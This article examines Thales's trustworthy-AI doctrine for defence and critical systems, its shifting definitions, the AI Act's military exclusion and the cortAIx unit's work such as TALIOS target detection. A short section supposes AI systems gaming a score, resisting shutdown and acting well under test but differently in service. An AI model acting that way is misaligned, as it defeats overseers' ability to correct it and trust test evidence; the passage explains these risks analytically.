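# Thales's trustworthy-AI doctrine for defence systems and its cortAIx unit

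## Thales, critical systems and two meanings of AI safety

Thales is a French defence, aerospace and digital security company with about 85,000 employees. It makes radars, sonars, missiles, cockpit electronics and satellites, as well as passports and payment cards. Since 2019 it has held that artificial intelligence in its products must be transparent, understandable and ethical, a doctrine it shortens to TrUE AI, and since March 2024 it has grouped its AI work in a unit named cortAIx. The doctrine is mainly about critical systems, whose failure can kill people. Engineers had methods for approving such systems long before machine learning, and much of what Thales now proposes is an attempt to extend those methods to software that learns from data.

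### The company, its customers and its owners

Thales reported sales of €22.1 billion for 2025, with €12.2 billion from its Defence segment, €5.9 billion from Aerospace and €3.9 billion from Cyber & Digital. Its large orders that year included 5,000 air-defence missiles for the British Ministry of Defence, the sonar suite for France's next ballistic-missile submarines, ammunition for Ukraine, a lunar lander for the European Space Agency and in-flight entertainment for an American airline's Boeing 777s.

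Sales by segment don't clearly show who is buying, because Aerospace sells to governments and armed forces as well as to airlines. According to Thales' *Consolidated Financial Statements at 31 December 2025* (2026), 56% of 2025 sales were military and 44% civil, compared with 54% military the year before. European rearmament has since enlarged the order book without clearly increasing the military share. Thales took €19.1 billion in orders in the first nine months of 2026, of which €11.3 billion was for defence, but aerospace orders grew twice as fast as defence orders, according to the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's report *Thales dopé par le réarmement européen et les contrats de défense* (2026).

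The French state is Thales's largest customer and largest shareholder. It bought around €4.5 billion of goods and services in 2025, a fifth of the company's sales and more than four times what the next-largest customer, the British government, spent. At the end of that year it held 26.60% of the shares and 36.35% of the votes, according to Thales's *Investor Relations* page. Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter, held 26.59% of the shares and 29.91% of the votes. It is also a customer, with about €1 billion of export business in 2025.

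Most of the state's purchases go through the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the defence procurement agency, which also decides whether French military equipment is fit to accept. The officials who assess a Thales AI component for the French forces therefore work for the French state, Thales's largest shareholder. Their assessment is less independent than the one an airliner gets from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which owns no part of any manufacturer. This doesn't necessarily make them lenient, since French soldiers and sailors depend on the equipment.

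### Critical systems

Thales defines a critical system as one whose failure can have serious consequences: environmental harm, substantial material damage, severe injuries or loss of life. Its examples include aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and bank payments. The clearest civil case is an airliner's flight-control system, the computers that turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces.

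A good military example is the SAMP/T NG, a ground-based air-defence system from a European consortium of Thales and the missile maker MBDA. It can fail by missing an incoming missile or by firing on an airliner. A train can brake when there is doubt about whether it is safe to continue, and engineers rely heavily on such safe states. An air-defence battery has no equivalent, because holding fire can be a fatal mistake.

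### Approval before machine learning

A stall warning is the alarm that tells a pilot the wing is about to lose lift. Its development starts with a requirement, for example that the alarm must sound within half a second when the angle between wing and airflow passes a given value. Engineers break this down into requirements on the software, then into smaller ones detailed enough to program from, and a programmer writes the code. Engineers then test each piece, the pieces together, and the complete system in its aircraft. This process is called the V-cycle because it is drawn as a V, with the steps from requirement to code going down one side and the tests going up the other.

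Verification checks whether the product meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are complete and right for the intended use. An alarm that sounds at exactly the specified angle passes verification even if that angle is wrong for the wing, a mistake that only validation can catch.

Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) lists ED-12C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, as part of the existing framework for its aviation work. ED-12C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Developers must trace every requirement to code and to a test, and must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement. At the top level, tests must also show that each condition in every decision can change the outcome on its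 own. An authority such as EASA then certifies the aircraft based on this evidence, while a military customer qualifies equipment against its contract.

This argument never rested on testing alone. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. No test campaign comes close to that, so for software ED-12C requires a disciplined process and a structure that people can inspect, rather than a measured failure rate. An engineer reading the stall-warning code can see that it makes a single comparison against a threshold, so one test below the threshold, one at it and one above it can stand in for thousands of untested angles.

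### Where a neural network stops fitting

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, can number in the millions or billions. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of labelled examples come close to the labels.

The problems start with the requirements. Engineers can write "recognise a tank" at the top of the V-model, but they can't break it down into statements about pixels, which is usually why they chose machine learning. The training examples therefore replace the detailed requirements. If none of them shows a tank in snow, nobody has specified what the network should do with one.

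Tracing code to requirements fails for a related reason. The program that runs a network may be a few hundred lines of correct multiplication and addition, none of which refer to tanks. The network's ability to recognise tanks comes from its weights, and engineers cannot match an individual weight to a requirement. Traditional measures of test coverage also lose their meaning, because one photograph exercises nearly every line of the program, and a team could report full coverage after testing very few images.

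The number of possible inputs also makes testing difficult. A 32-by-32 grey picture, far smaller than anything a real sensor produces, has 1,024 pixels with 256 possible shades each. That makes 256^1024 possible pictures, or about 10^2466, while the observable universe holds around 10^80 atoms. Size is only part of the difficulty, because ordinary software also has more possible inputs than anyone could test. But engineers can see from ordinary code which inputs it treats alike, so they can test a few and rely on the results for the rest. They can't do this with a neural network, which may give different answers for two pictures that look identical to a person.

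The remaining methods are mostly statistical. If a network makes no mistakes on *n* independent test pictures, its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With 10,000 test pictures, that bound is 3 errors in 10,000, which still allows about 27 errors an hour for a camera taking 25 pictures a second. The bound holds only if the pictures in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test pictures.

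That last condition is hard to meet. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) contrasts classical critical systems, whose surroundings are largely static and predictable, with AI-enabled ones that have to cope with an open environment. The contrast seems overdrawn for defence, where radar has never had predictable surroundings, but it holds for the new tasks. Engineers use neural networks to interpret camera images, speech and cluttered radar returns because these inputs vary too much for hand-written rules. That variety also makes complete testing impossible.

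Thales names much the same obstacles: application domains with too many dimensions to define, vulnerability to cyberattack, and the difficulty of replicating the results of "inherently non-deterministic algorithms". Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. But a finished network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same input, so an assessor can rerun a test on it. For such a network, repeatability is a smaller worry than similar inputs that nobody has tested.

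*A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) already held that the process models for classical software and hardware do not apply directly to AI. Fateh Kaakai, a researcher at Thales, points out in the company's *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* that flight controls in commercial aircraft contain no AI, and EASA does not currently envisage allowing it in the most critical functions. His colleague Juliette Mattioli argues that "simply saying that it works is not enough" and that the builder must prove it does.

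The problem applies to learned and very complex systems, not to everything called AI. Thales and others have long fielded simple rule-based programs, for instance to predict when a part needs maintenance, and these have met the existing standards. Their rules are written down, so engineers can check them using the V-cycle.

### Safety, security and robustness

Engineers use *safety* for protection against accidents and *security* for protection against attackers. Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes AI safety, which deals with inherent issues and unintended consequences, from AI security, which deals with external threats. *Robustness*, which is narrower than either, is the ability to keep performing when inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately altered.

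If a network fails to recognise a lorry because snow covers its roof, that is a safety problem. It is a security problem if an enemy paints the roof to cause the same failure, though the weakness in the network may be identical. Thales accepts that safety and security are not sharply separate in AI, because either an attacker or natural conditions can change the inputs in a way that produces a wrong output.

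The two still call for different evidence. Accidents happen at some frequency, so a low average error rate is useful evidence about them. But an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it every time. A network that is right on 99.99% of ordinary pictures may be wrong on every picture that a competent adversary prepares. Defence buyers therefore have to ask for evidence about both accidents and attacks, while the maker of a dialysis machine might manage mostly with evidence about accidents, plus ordinary cybersecurity.

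Nor does robustness amount to safety. A system can do the wrong thing very steadily, in all weathers and under attack.

### Two uses of "AI safety"

For the engineer, safety means freedom from unacceptable harm in a specified use. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, defines it similarly, as freedom from unacceptable risk. Some risk therefore remains, and somebody with authority has agreed to it. Because safety is judged for a specified use, the engineer takes the system's purpose as given, and a missile's purpose is destruction. The engineer asks whether the missile might explode in its launcher or strike the wrong target, but doesn't count harm to the intended target as a failure. Whether anyone should have fired the missile is a question for law and ethics.

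Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, use "AI safety" more broadly. For them, it covers wrong goals, dangerous capabilities and the loss of human control as well as accidents. In the first three cases, the system may be working without a fault in the engineer's sense.

Wrong goals are the problem closest to ordinary engineering. A team might train software in simulation to defend a ship against drones, and score it by the number of drones it shoots down. Software that ignores the enemy's launcher and waits for more drones will then score higher than software that destroys the launcher at once. The code is correct and the network may be robust, but the ship is in more danger. Sometimes this is a validation failure, caused by a bad requirement of the kind the V-cycle exists to catch. The harder case is a network that has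 learned a goal slightly different from the one its trainers intended, when both goals lead to the same behaviour in every test anyone thought to run.

Dangerous capabilities fit the engineer's view of safety less well. A language model that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent has not malfunctioned. The harm comes from someone using the model for a purpose outside its specified use, so a hazard analysis of the specified use may miss it.

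Loss of control is a deeper problem because it can make the test evidence itself unreliable. A system that plans towards a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown or correction, since it can't reach the goal if it is switched off. If it can also tell a test from real service, it may behave well in the test and differently in service. Every method in this section, including the V-cycle and the statistics, assumes that a system behaves the same way in both, which is a safe assumption for a stall warning.

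How much of the broader meaning applies depends on the system. A network that sorts radar echoes into birds and drones makes no plans, so the engineer's questions cover most of what could go wrong with it, apart from how people use its output. They cover less of what could go wrong with software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, which defence companies are now working on as well. One Thales project, GenAI4MCS, combines large language models with software agents and aims to build "autonomous and adaptive conversational assistants" for command and control systems.

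## How Thales defines trustworthy AI

Since 2019 Thales has explained what it means by trustworthy AI in a press release, an ethics charter and three technical papers. The documents use the same few words, such as *transparent*, *reliable* and *ethical*, but with different meanings, even between January and June 2026. A customer who wants proof that a product is transparent therefore first has to ask which document's definition the supplier is using.

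### The 2019 launch

Thales launched TrUE AI at the Paris Air Show in June 2019. In the press release, Thales (2019) called an AI system transparent if users can see the data it used to reach a conclusion, understandable if it can explain and justify its results, and ethical if it follows "objective standards protocols, laws, and human rights".

The launch was partly an answer to public fear. The release mentions the popular fictional idea of machines rising against humans. Marko Erman, the chief technology officer, said Thales needed a framework to put AI in context and prevent the kind of fear inspired by the *Terminator* films. "We don't believe AI is a threat to humanity," he said, according to the aviation trade publication AIN's *AI Is Opportunity Not Threat, Says Thales*. He said a machine was "unable to develop its own plan", though it could malfunction or be misused, and that users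 would be able to intervene if things went wrong.

His reason is less convincing now. In the conclusion of its June 2026 paper, Thales describes AI agents that carry out complex tasks on their own and calls for enhanced supervision to keep their actions "aligned with human intent and societal values".

Erman had also answered the easier fear. A weapon can be dangerous without having plans of its own, and autonomous weapons were already controversial in Europe in 2019. Breaking Defense's *Ethics At Heart Of Thales' AI Strategy* (2019) mentioned the controversy in covering the launch and reported that the DGA was testing an AI target-recognition system for the Rafale, so the doctrine had to cover software that helps people choose targets from the beginning. David Sadek, who directed AI research at Thales, was more careful than Erman. He said it was "not up to Thales to decide what is or is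 not ethical", and that the company's task was to build technology with which customers could apply ethical principles.

### The Digital Ethics Charter

Thales published its Digital Ethics Charter in 2022 to coincide with European Sustainable Development Week, according to the company's *A human-centred approach to digital technologies*. Only three of the charter's ten commitments are specifically about AI: keeping humans in control of it, making it transparent, and tackling discriminatory bias. The other seven concern privacy, cybersecurity, climate change, frugal use of data, eco-design, digital inclusion and staff training.

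Thales revised the charter in October 2025, and the second commitment became noticeably weaker. A Thales web summary still has what seems to be the earlier wording, which commits the company to explaining the rules its algorithms follow and giving details of their design, as far as confidentiality allows. The current version, Thales' *Digital Ethics Charter* (2026), commits it to indicating the type of AI in a system and specifying how the AI functions interact with other components and with people. A line in the manual reading "convolutional neural network, feeds the tracker, operator confirms" would probably be enough, though the customer would learn nothing from it about how the network works internally.

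There is a decent case for the change, though, because nobody can state the rules by which a large neural network operates, so Thales could keep the old commitment only for simpler systems. In the new wording, Thales also states a preference for hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit knowledge and is easier to explain. In the same revision Thales loosened its commitment on human control to allow for systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene in real time.

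Each commitment comes with an example. These include automated passport gates, SIM cards, air traffic management servers and a tool for scheduling naval ship maintenance, but no weapons.

### The technical papers of 2024 and 2026

In its November 2024 position paper on critical systems, Thales named four prerequisites for certifying a critical AI system: validity, explainability, security and responsibility. These terms, especially the engineering term "validity", are closer to what a certification authority would ask for than the 2019 terms, which described what a user should be able to see and understand.

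The January 2026 engineering paper contains two definitions of trustworthy AI. The main text keeps the three words from 2019 and adds the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, as an example of the laws that ethical AI follows. The introduction defines trustworthy AI as "valid, explainable, robust and responsible", and a footnote attributes that list to the TrUE definition too. The paper does not comment on the fact that *robust* replaces *secure* in this list.

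By June the acronym had become TRUE, with an R for *reliable*. Thales cites the January paper for its description of the four-word version, but the English text of that paper has only three words. In an article about the June paper, Thales also dates the four-word version to 2019, but that year's press release had three. These discrepancies look more like untidy editing than a change of policy. Still, the new word adds a needed requirement, because a detector with transparent data, explainable results and no legal violations could still miss half the tanks in front of it.

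| Document | Headline terms | Transparent | Understandable or explainable | Ethical or responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales, 2019 launch | Transparent, understandable, ethical | Users see the data behind a conclusion | Explains and justifies results | Follows standards, laws and human rights |
| Thales, charter, earlier wording | Ten commitments | No separate definition | Thales explains the algorithms' rules and design | Bias checks, human control, privacy |
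| Thales, November 2024 | Valid, explainable, secure, responsible | Thales shares operating rules and design, subject to confidentiality | Gives reasons suited to the audience | Follows the charter and the AI Act |
| Thales, charter, October 2025 | Ten commitments | Thales states the type of AI and its interactions | No separate definition | Bias checks, human control, privacy |
| Thales, January 2026 | Transparent, understandable, ethical; also valid, explainable, robust, responsible | Users see the relevant data | Explains and justifies results | Follows standards, laws such as the AI Act, and human rights |
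| Thales, June 2026 | Transparent, reliable, understandable, ethical; also four pillars | Clear design and deployment guidelines, confidentiality, consent | Openness about use and results | Regulatory compliance, standards, non-discrimination |

The meaning of *transparent* changes the most, from what happens at the operator's screen in 2019 to the supplier's documentation in the June 2026 version of the acronym. *Understandable* has taken over the earlier meaning of *transparent*, since the June paper explains it as transparency about usage and results.

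Besides the acronym, the June paper sets out 23 principles under four pillars: validity and safety, security, transparency and explainability, and responsibility. Thales took most of the wording from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and ISO. The paper briefly describes safety as being about "inherent issues and unintended consequences" and security as being about "external threats".

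Thales puts human oversight under security, with cybersecurity and privacy, which is odd by those definitions. The security pillar is meant for cyberattacks and other outside threats, but a person who supervises an AI system is mostly there to catch the system's own mistakes, which Thales counts as a safety matter. The Commission's guidelines gave human agency and oversight its own heading, the first of seven. Thales's choice is defensible, since an operator who can disconnect a hijacked drone improves security. But if this grouping decides who writes the oversight requirement, cybersecurity engineers will write it, and the people analysing accidents may never see it.

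The definition is also loose. Under it, oversight ensures that a system doesn't take critical decisions autonomously and "remains under human control or does not cause adverse effects". The "or" means that a system nobody controls could pass if it hasn't caused any adverse effects.

### What would count as evidence

In the January paper, Thales concedes that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure trustworthiness, because it isn't a physical quantity and "does not have units". Engineers can instead score separate attributes and combine the scores. Anyone seeking evidence that a system is trustworthy therefore has to ask for evidence of each attribute.

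*Valid* is the easiest to test. Thales's definition is that a system does what it is supposed to do, all of it, and nothing else. For a detector, two standard measures come close to the last two parts. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, so it measures "all of it". Precision is the share of its detections that really are targets, which partly covers "nothing else". Thales also mentions the F-score, which merges the two into one number:

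F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test scene contains 100 tanks among many civilian vehicles. One detector finds 95 of the tanks and wrongly flags 20 civilian vehicles. Another finds only 80 tanks but wrongly flags just one civilian vehicle. Both have an F-score of 0.88. An army might well prefer the first detector for warning its own troops, but in a system that guides weapons, that detector would put 19 more civilian vehicles at risk. A single score can't show that a system is valid. A customer needs both precision (the share of flagged vehicles that are tanks) and recall (the share of tanks found), with a minimum for each written down before the test.

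The "nothing else" requirement remains the hard part, because precision only measures errors on the test pictures. In ordinary software, engineers enforce it by removing code that doesn't trace back to a requirement, but they can't do this with a neural network's weights. Validity also holds only for the operating conditions the supplier has described. Thales gives the example of an enemy who covers his tanks with vegetation overnight, after which earlier test results may no longer apply.

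*Reliable*, in the ISO definition that Thales uses, means "consistent intended behavior and results". One of the metrics in the January paper is Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that researchers devised to measure how far several human raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If several training runs produce networks that agree on 95% of images, and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.9, which most statisticians would call excellent. But the networks could agree on the same wrong answers. If no training picture showed a tank in snow, they might all miss it, and kappa would still be perfect. Kappa measures the "consistent" part of the definition but not the "intended" part. For a critical system, better evidence would be the number of failures over many hours of realistic use, broken down by conditions.

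The evidence needed to show that a system is *transparent* depends on which year's definition is used. Under the 2019 definition, an assessor could pick an alert and check whether an operator at the console can call up the radar track or image behind it. "The data used to arrive at a conclusion" could also mean the training data, which would be much harder to provide. Thomas Delavallade, one of Thales's AI specialists, seems to want both. He told Thales that after an incident, investigators need to know how the model reached its decision and which training data it relied on. Keeping a record of the training set is straightforward, but working out which of a million training pictures led a network to a particular answer is still a research problem. Under the June 2026 wording, a supplier could satisfy an assessor with a set of guidelines, possibly without the assessor ever checking what the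 operator can see on screen.

To be *understandable*, a system must do more than produce an explanation. Thales makes this point in the 2024 paper, which distinguishes explainable AI from AI that is merely persuasive. Asked whether an elephant's egg or a whale's egg is heavier, an early version of ChatGPT chose the elephant's and gave a well-built explanation that would convince a child. A proper test would show operators a set of recommendations, some of which the experimenters know to be wrong, and give explanations to only half the operators. If the explanations help operators reject the wrong recommendations, they are useful. If they only make operators accept more recommendations, right or wrong, they are merely persuasive, and in a cockpit or a command post that makes matters worse.

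The June paper sets a very high standard for accountability, perhaps unintentionally. It groups accountability with transparency and adopts a requirement from the engineering body IEEE that a system give an "unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". Few neural networks could meet this as written. Unless Thales means it as an aim, the requirement rules out much of the image recognition that the company sells.

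A claim that a system is *secure* should be supported by a record of attacks on it, with enough detail about the attackers' skill, time and access for a reader to judge how significant their failure is. A claim that it is *responsible* needs something simpler, the name of whoever answers for the outcome. The June paper doesn't provide this. It places responsibility primarily with the "stakeholders", which it defines, following the OECD, to include everyone whom an AI system affects. Read literally, this makes the driver of a wrongly targeted lorry partly responsible for the targeting. Thales plainly doesn't mean that, and the paper elsewhere separates the duties of designers from those of users, but the definition is too broad to help an investigator establish who was responsible.

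Thales also lists three "results" for the TRUE approach in the June paper: a clear framework, greater trust in its solutions, and the company's position as a reliable and responsible partner. None is a test result. It would be unfair to expect trial data on a targeting pod in a public paper, but Thales could publish figures for its civil products. Thales says in the charter that it already submits all its biometric algorithms to NIST, the American standards agency, for testing, so products that aren't secret can be measured independently.

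### Ethics as compliance

Thales defines *ethical* mostly as legal and regulatory compliance, which gives engineers less practical guidance than most of the definitions above. In 2019 the term meant following standards, laws and human rights. In the June 2026 version of the acronym, it means "Regulatory compliance, adherence to standards" and the promotion of non-discrimination and equality. The June paper also gives a broader definition based on moral principles rooted in the values of society, but it then says that developers apply these principles specifically by upholding fundamental rights and complying with regulations.

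Sadek's remark at the air show is the best argument for this approach. Few people would want an arms company's engineers to decide which wars are just. Parliaments make laws, courts interpret them, and outsiders can check whether a product complies. Somebody could at least disprove a company's claim that it follows the law, which isn't true of many corporate ethics statements.

But if *ethical* only means obeying the law, the word adds nothing to the doctrine, because every company already has to do that. This definition also makes the ethics of a product depend on where Thales sells it, since the same surveillance camera may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. And where no law applies, a system would count as ethical whatever it did.

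The principles that Thales borrowed also fit its civil products much better than its weapons. Under validity and safety, the June paper quotes the Commission's requirement that a system do what it is supposed to do "without harming living beings or the environment". Thales applies the doctrine to all its products, including missiles. For a missile, the requirement only makes sense if "harming" means harming the wrong people, and determining who they are requires the law of armed conflict. In the pillars, Thales mentions international human rights law, a different body of law that mostly concerns how governments treat people under their authority.

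### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The AI Act is the law Thales cites most often. In its 2024 paper, the company announced that it would speed up the use of AI in critical systems, "particularly within the defence sector", while adhering to the Act's framework. But Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public or private organisations. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to that paragraph.

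The Commission's first draft excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes, according to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a briefing from a non-profit law centre in The Hague. Negotiators settled the present wording, which adds defence and national security, in the final stages of the talks. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog think a future court ruling or other laws may limit the exclusion's effect, partly because national security is hard to tell apart from ordinary public security. Such limits could matter for surveillance systems but are unlikely to bring missiles under the Act.

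Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a system depends on what the system is for, regardless of who makes it. *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, sets out the consequences. If Thales develops an image detector for TALIOS, its targeting pod for the Rafale, and sells it only for that use, the Act doesn't apply. If Thales also sells the detector to a border police force, the Act applies and Thales has to make the detector comply. If an army buys a civil detector and uses it in combat, the Act doesn't cover that use.

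Thales openly explains, in a box in its article on the June paper, that military systems fall outside the Act. Delavallade says in the same article that defence applications are not currently subject to these requirements. The problem is that Thales's definitions give compliance with the Act as an example of what makes AI ethical without adding that the example doesn't apply to its weapons, even though military customers bring in more than half of its sales.

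Even for civil systems, the Act doesn't yet justify much of Thales's reliance on it. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and to 2028 for another, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. AI inside an aircraft falls mainly under civil aviation law, which the same amendments changed, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Act will probably affect Thales most directly in its identity and biometrics business, which is a small part of the company.

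### What applies to a weapon instead

The recital justifies excluding defence on the ground that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This reasoning has some merit. The law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. France is a party to the Protocol. A law like the AI Act, which the Union wrote largely with employers, banks, police forces and product makers in mind, would not contain these rules.

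International law doesn't cover everything in the Act, however. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness, and an outside authority can inspect all of these. The law of armed conflict regulates how forces may use a weapon, and has no article on training data quality. Article 36 requires the state, not the manufacturer, to review weapons, and governments rarely publish their reviews. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, listed first among the legal texts in Thales's June paper, also excludes national defence.

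For a French weapon, these engineering requirements have to come from the contract and the DGA's qualification process. They may well be stricter than the Act's, since the DGA knows much more about radar than a market surveillance authority does. But hardly any outsiders can check, and the DGA is part of the French state, Thales's largest shareholder. Thales is helping to write standards for AI in French military systems as part of a group under the DGA and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. Once those standards exist, "adherence to standards" will at least have a definite meaning for weapons.

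Thales can reasonably reply to all this that its doctrine never depended on the AI Act. The company introduced TrUE AI in 2019, five years before the Act came into force, and applies both the doctrine and the charter to every product, including weapons. Delavallade says that Thales already designs full traceability into its defence systems, although no regulation requires it. That is plausible, because an air force has its own reasons to want to know why a targeting pod made a mistake. Weapon makers also face controls that makers of office software don't. Thales can't export a missile from France without a government licence, and the Arms Trade Treaty forbids states from authorising a sale if they know that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or attacks on civilians. Thales's *Engaging with our stakeholders* says the company argued for worldwide controls during the negotiations on that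 treaty. When outsiders asked about its surveillance technology in the Middle East and North Africa, Thales pointed to its human-rights due diligence plan, which French law requires large companies to have.

Thales has also begun to apply the charter in its engineering work. In Thales' *Responsible AI in action*, Sadek and Juliette Mattioli describe a governance structure set up in late 2024 to assess every AI product against set criteria. A pilot for 2025 was to apply six of the ten commitments (human control, transparency, privacy, security, frugal data and bias) to a first group of use cases. Thales also planned checks that a project must pass before it moves to the next stage of technical maturity, and it puts AI clauses into its suppliers' contracts. The June 2026 paper describes the charter at some length but gives no results from the pilot.

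Thales's weapons are therefore still subject to law, and the reply answers the charge that the AI Act's exclusion leaves nothing in its place. It is less convincing on the qualities the doctrine is about. An export licence mainly concerns who gets the weapon and what they are likely to do with it, and has little to do with whether its software is transparent or understandable. For those qualities, a military customer can rely on its contract, but everyone else has only the charter, which Thales can change on its own authority, as it did in October 2025 when it rewrote the commitments on human control and transparency. By contrast, the European Union had to pass a new regulation in public to postpone the AI Act's duties for civil systems.

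## What cortAIx is and what it does

Thales announced cortAIx on 28 March 2024, at a media day about AI in critical environments, under the headline "Thales speeds up its development of AI for defence". The company calls the unit an accelerator, and formed much of it by putting one name on researchers and engineers who already worked in its laboratories and product divisions. This often makes it hard to separate what cortAIx has built from what Thales would have built anyway.

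Thales had already used the name cortAIx around 2017 for a new AI research centre in Montreal. The centre had about 50 planned jobs and a mission to build safe and ethical AI that leaves decisions to people.

### Labs, Factory and Sensors

Labs, based at Saclay near Paris, does the research. In its November 2024 position paper, Thales says Labs supplies software components, demonstrators, and methods and tools for engineering trustworthy AI. Some of this goes to Factory and some directly to the business units that make Thales's equipment.

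Factory turns use cases for system data into products, at first for defence customers. In Naval Group's interview *cortAIx* (2026), Mickael Brossard, the chief executive of cortAIx, explains that system AI analyses large volumes of data from many sources and gives operators predictions and recommendations, for example about where to send a group of drones or when a ship will need a part. His teams first check that the need is real and that AI would help. They then define the product in workshops and build it in three-week stages. A project takes three to nine months, depending on whether the customer wants an exploration, a demonstrator or an industrial product.

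Sensors is only loosely a department, because AI work on radars, sonars and cameras stays in the business units that design them. This makes technical sense, since a radar produces terabytes of data an hour and an electronic-warfare system produces petabytes, too much for a neural network to take in raw. Someone who understands the instrument has to write the processing that reduces the signal to tracks of moving objects, so it helps to have the AI engineers sitting next to the radar engineers. But the arrangement also means that cortAIx includes teams whose products, schedules and customers belong to other parts of Thales.

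Brossard ran Factory before he became chief executive. According to Adopt AI's *Mickael Brossard*, a conference biography, he was previously a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and its AI arm, QuantumBlack. Cedric Demeure heads Labs.

### Target detection in the TALIOS pod

The best-documented product is target detection in TALIOS, the Rafale's targeting pod. French crews first used the pod in combat in 2021, in a strike on Islamic State, according to Theatrum Belli's *TALIOS*. Until now, intelligence staff have analysed its images on the ground. In the new version, a computer in the pod, the Thales Neural Processor, runs a deep-learning network on the images during flight. The network finds objects such as vehicles and buildings, sorts them by type and picks out possible targets. The pilot sees these and decides whether to attack.

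The TALIOS upgrade project is at least five years older than cortAIx in its present form. The Aviationist's *Thales TALIOS Targeting Pod Receives AI Upgrade* (2024) reports that Thales proposed it in 2018 and won the contract in 2023. Jennings's *Thales installing AI on TALIOS pod for Rafale* reports that Thales credited cortAIx with developing the upgrade when announcing it in November 2024, and Forecast International's *The TALIOS Targeting Pod* (2026) attributes the processor to cortAIx. These attributions aren't exactly wrong, since Thales counts AI work in its sensor businesses as part of the unit.

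The route from research to aircraft also seems shorter than the three-part structure implies. Researchers supply techniques, engineers in the optronics business (cameras, infrared sensors and lasers) build them into the pod, crews test it in flight, and the DGA decides whether to accept it. Factory has no obvious role, because the network processes images from the pod's own sensors.

The engineers had two main problems, heat and data. A pod can get rid of very little heat, but networks of this kind usually run on powerful graphics processors. Thales' *Frugal AI* lists the company's remedies. Thales compresses the network, runs it on custom boards and on FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), and uses "mixture of experts" designs, in which only part of the network works on any one input. A compressed network may do worse on rare objects, so engineers can't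 assure it simply by carrying over test results from the full-size version.

Images of real targets are also scarce. Thales trained the network on pictures from test flights and classified material from the French forces, and it wants the forces to be able to keep improving the network with their own images. That makes sense when an enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. But retraining changes the network, so someone has to test it again before a pilot relies on it.

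Thales has most heavily promoted the claim that the AI analyses images a hundred times faster than the "current manual search system". At that rate, a search that takes an analyst five minutes would take three seconds. This is plausible, and valuable to a pilot who may have only minutes over an area, but speed does not show that the AI identifies targets correctly. The Aviationist expects the upgrade to reduce collateral damage, which would depend on the AI's accuracy. Thales's announcements give no rate of missed targets or false alarms, which is understandable for a military sensor but leaves outsiders unable to judge that accuracy.

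The module's entry into service seems to have slipped. In late 2024 it was planned for 2026, with a Rafale upgrade called F4.3. Thales has since written that the module is in flight tests and due in service "from 2027", though Theatrum Belli still gave 2026 in July 2026. Thales doesn't explain the difference. The cause could be a problem with the network or a delay in the whole upgrade, which includes a new missile, new radios and new cockpit displays. The DGA has been using trials of F4.3 to prepare for the upgrade's full qualification, according to Army Recognition's *New Rafale fighter jet F4.3 tested in multi-domain scenarios*.

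### How much of the growth is new hiring

When Thales launched cortAIx, it counted more than 600 AI experts, less than 1% of its 81,000 employees, and around 100 doctoral students. Almost all the experts were existing staff, since Thales presented them on the day it created the unit, and the French position paper describes cortAIx as bringing them together. Thales also counted more than a hundred products and services that used AI, which cortAIx likewise inherited.

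The next large increase came from Britain. Thales launched the British branch in February 2025 with £40 million in research funding, according to AI Magazine's *Thales in the UK* (2026). In its press release, Thales described 200 "new" specialists who would bring the worldwide total to 800. It also wrote that the branch would "sustain" 200 specialist roles by the end of 2025, a verb companies tend to use when some of the jobs already exist. Thales also mentions British work already under way, including AI for finding sea mines, so some of the 200 had probably been at the company for years, though it doesn't say how many.

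The published number of specialists has hardly changed since then. When a German site opened in January 2026, the fifth after France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore, Thales still gave the number as "over 800". Some recruitment could be lost in the rounding, but the new sites seem to have mostly brought together people Thales already employed. Thales has also done some outside hiring, advertising Factory jobs at Issy-les-Moulineaux, outside Paris, and others in Rennes.

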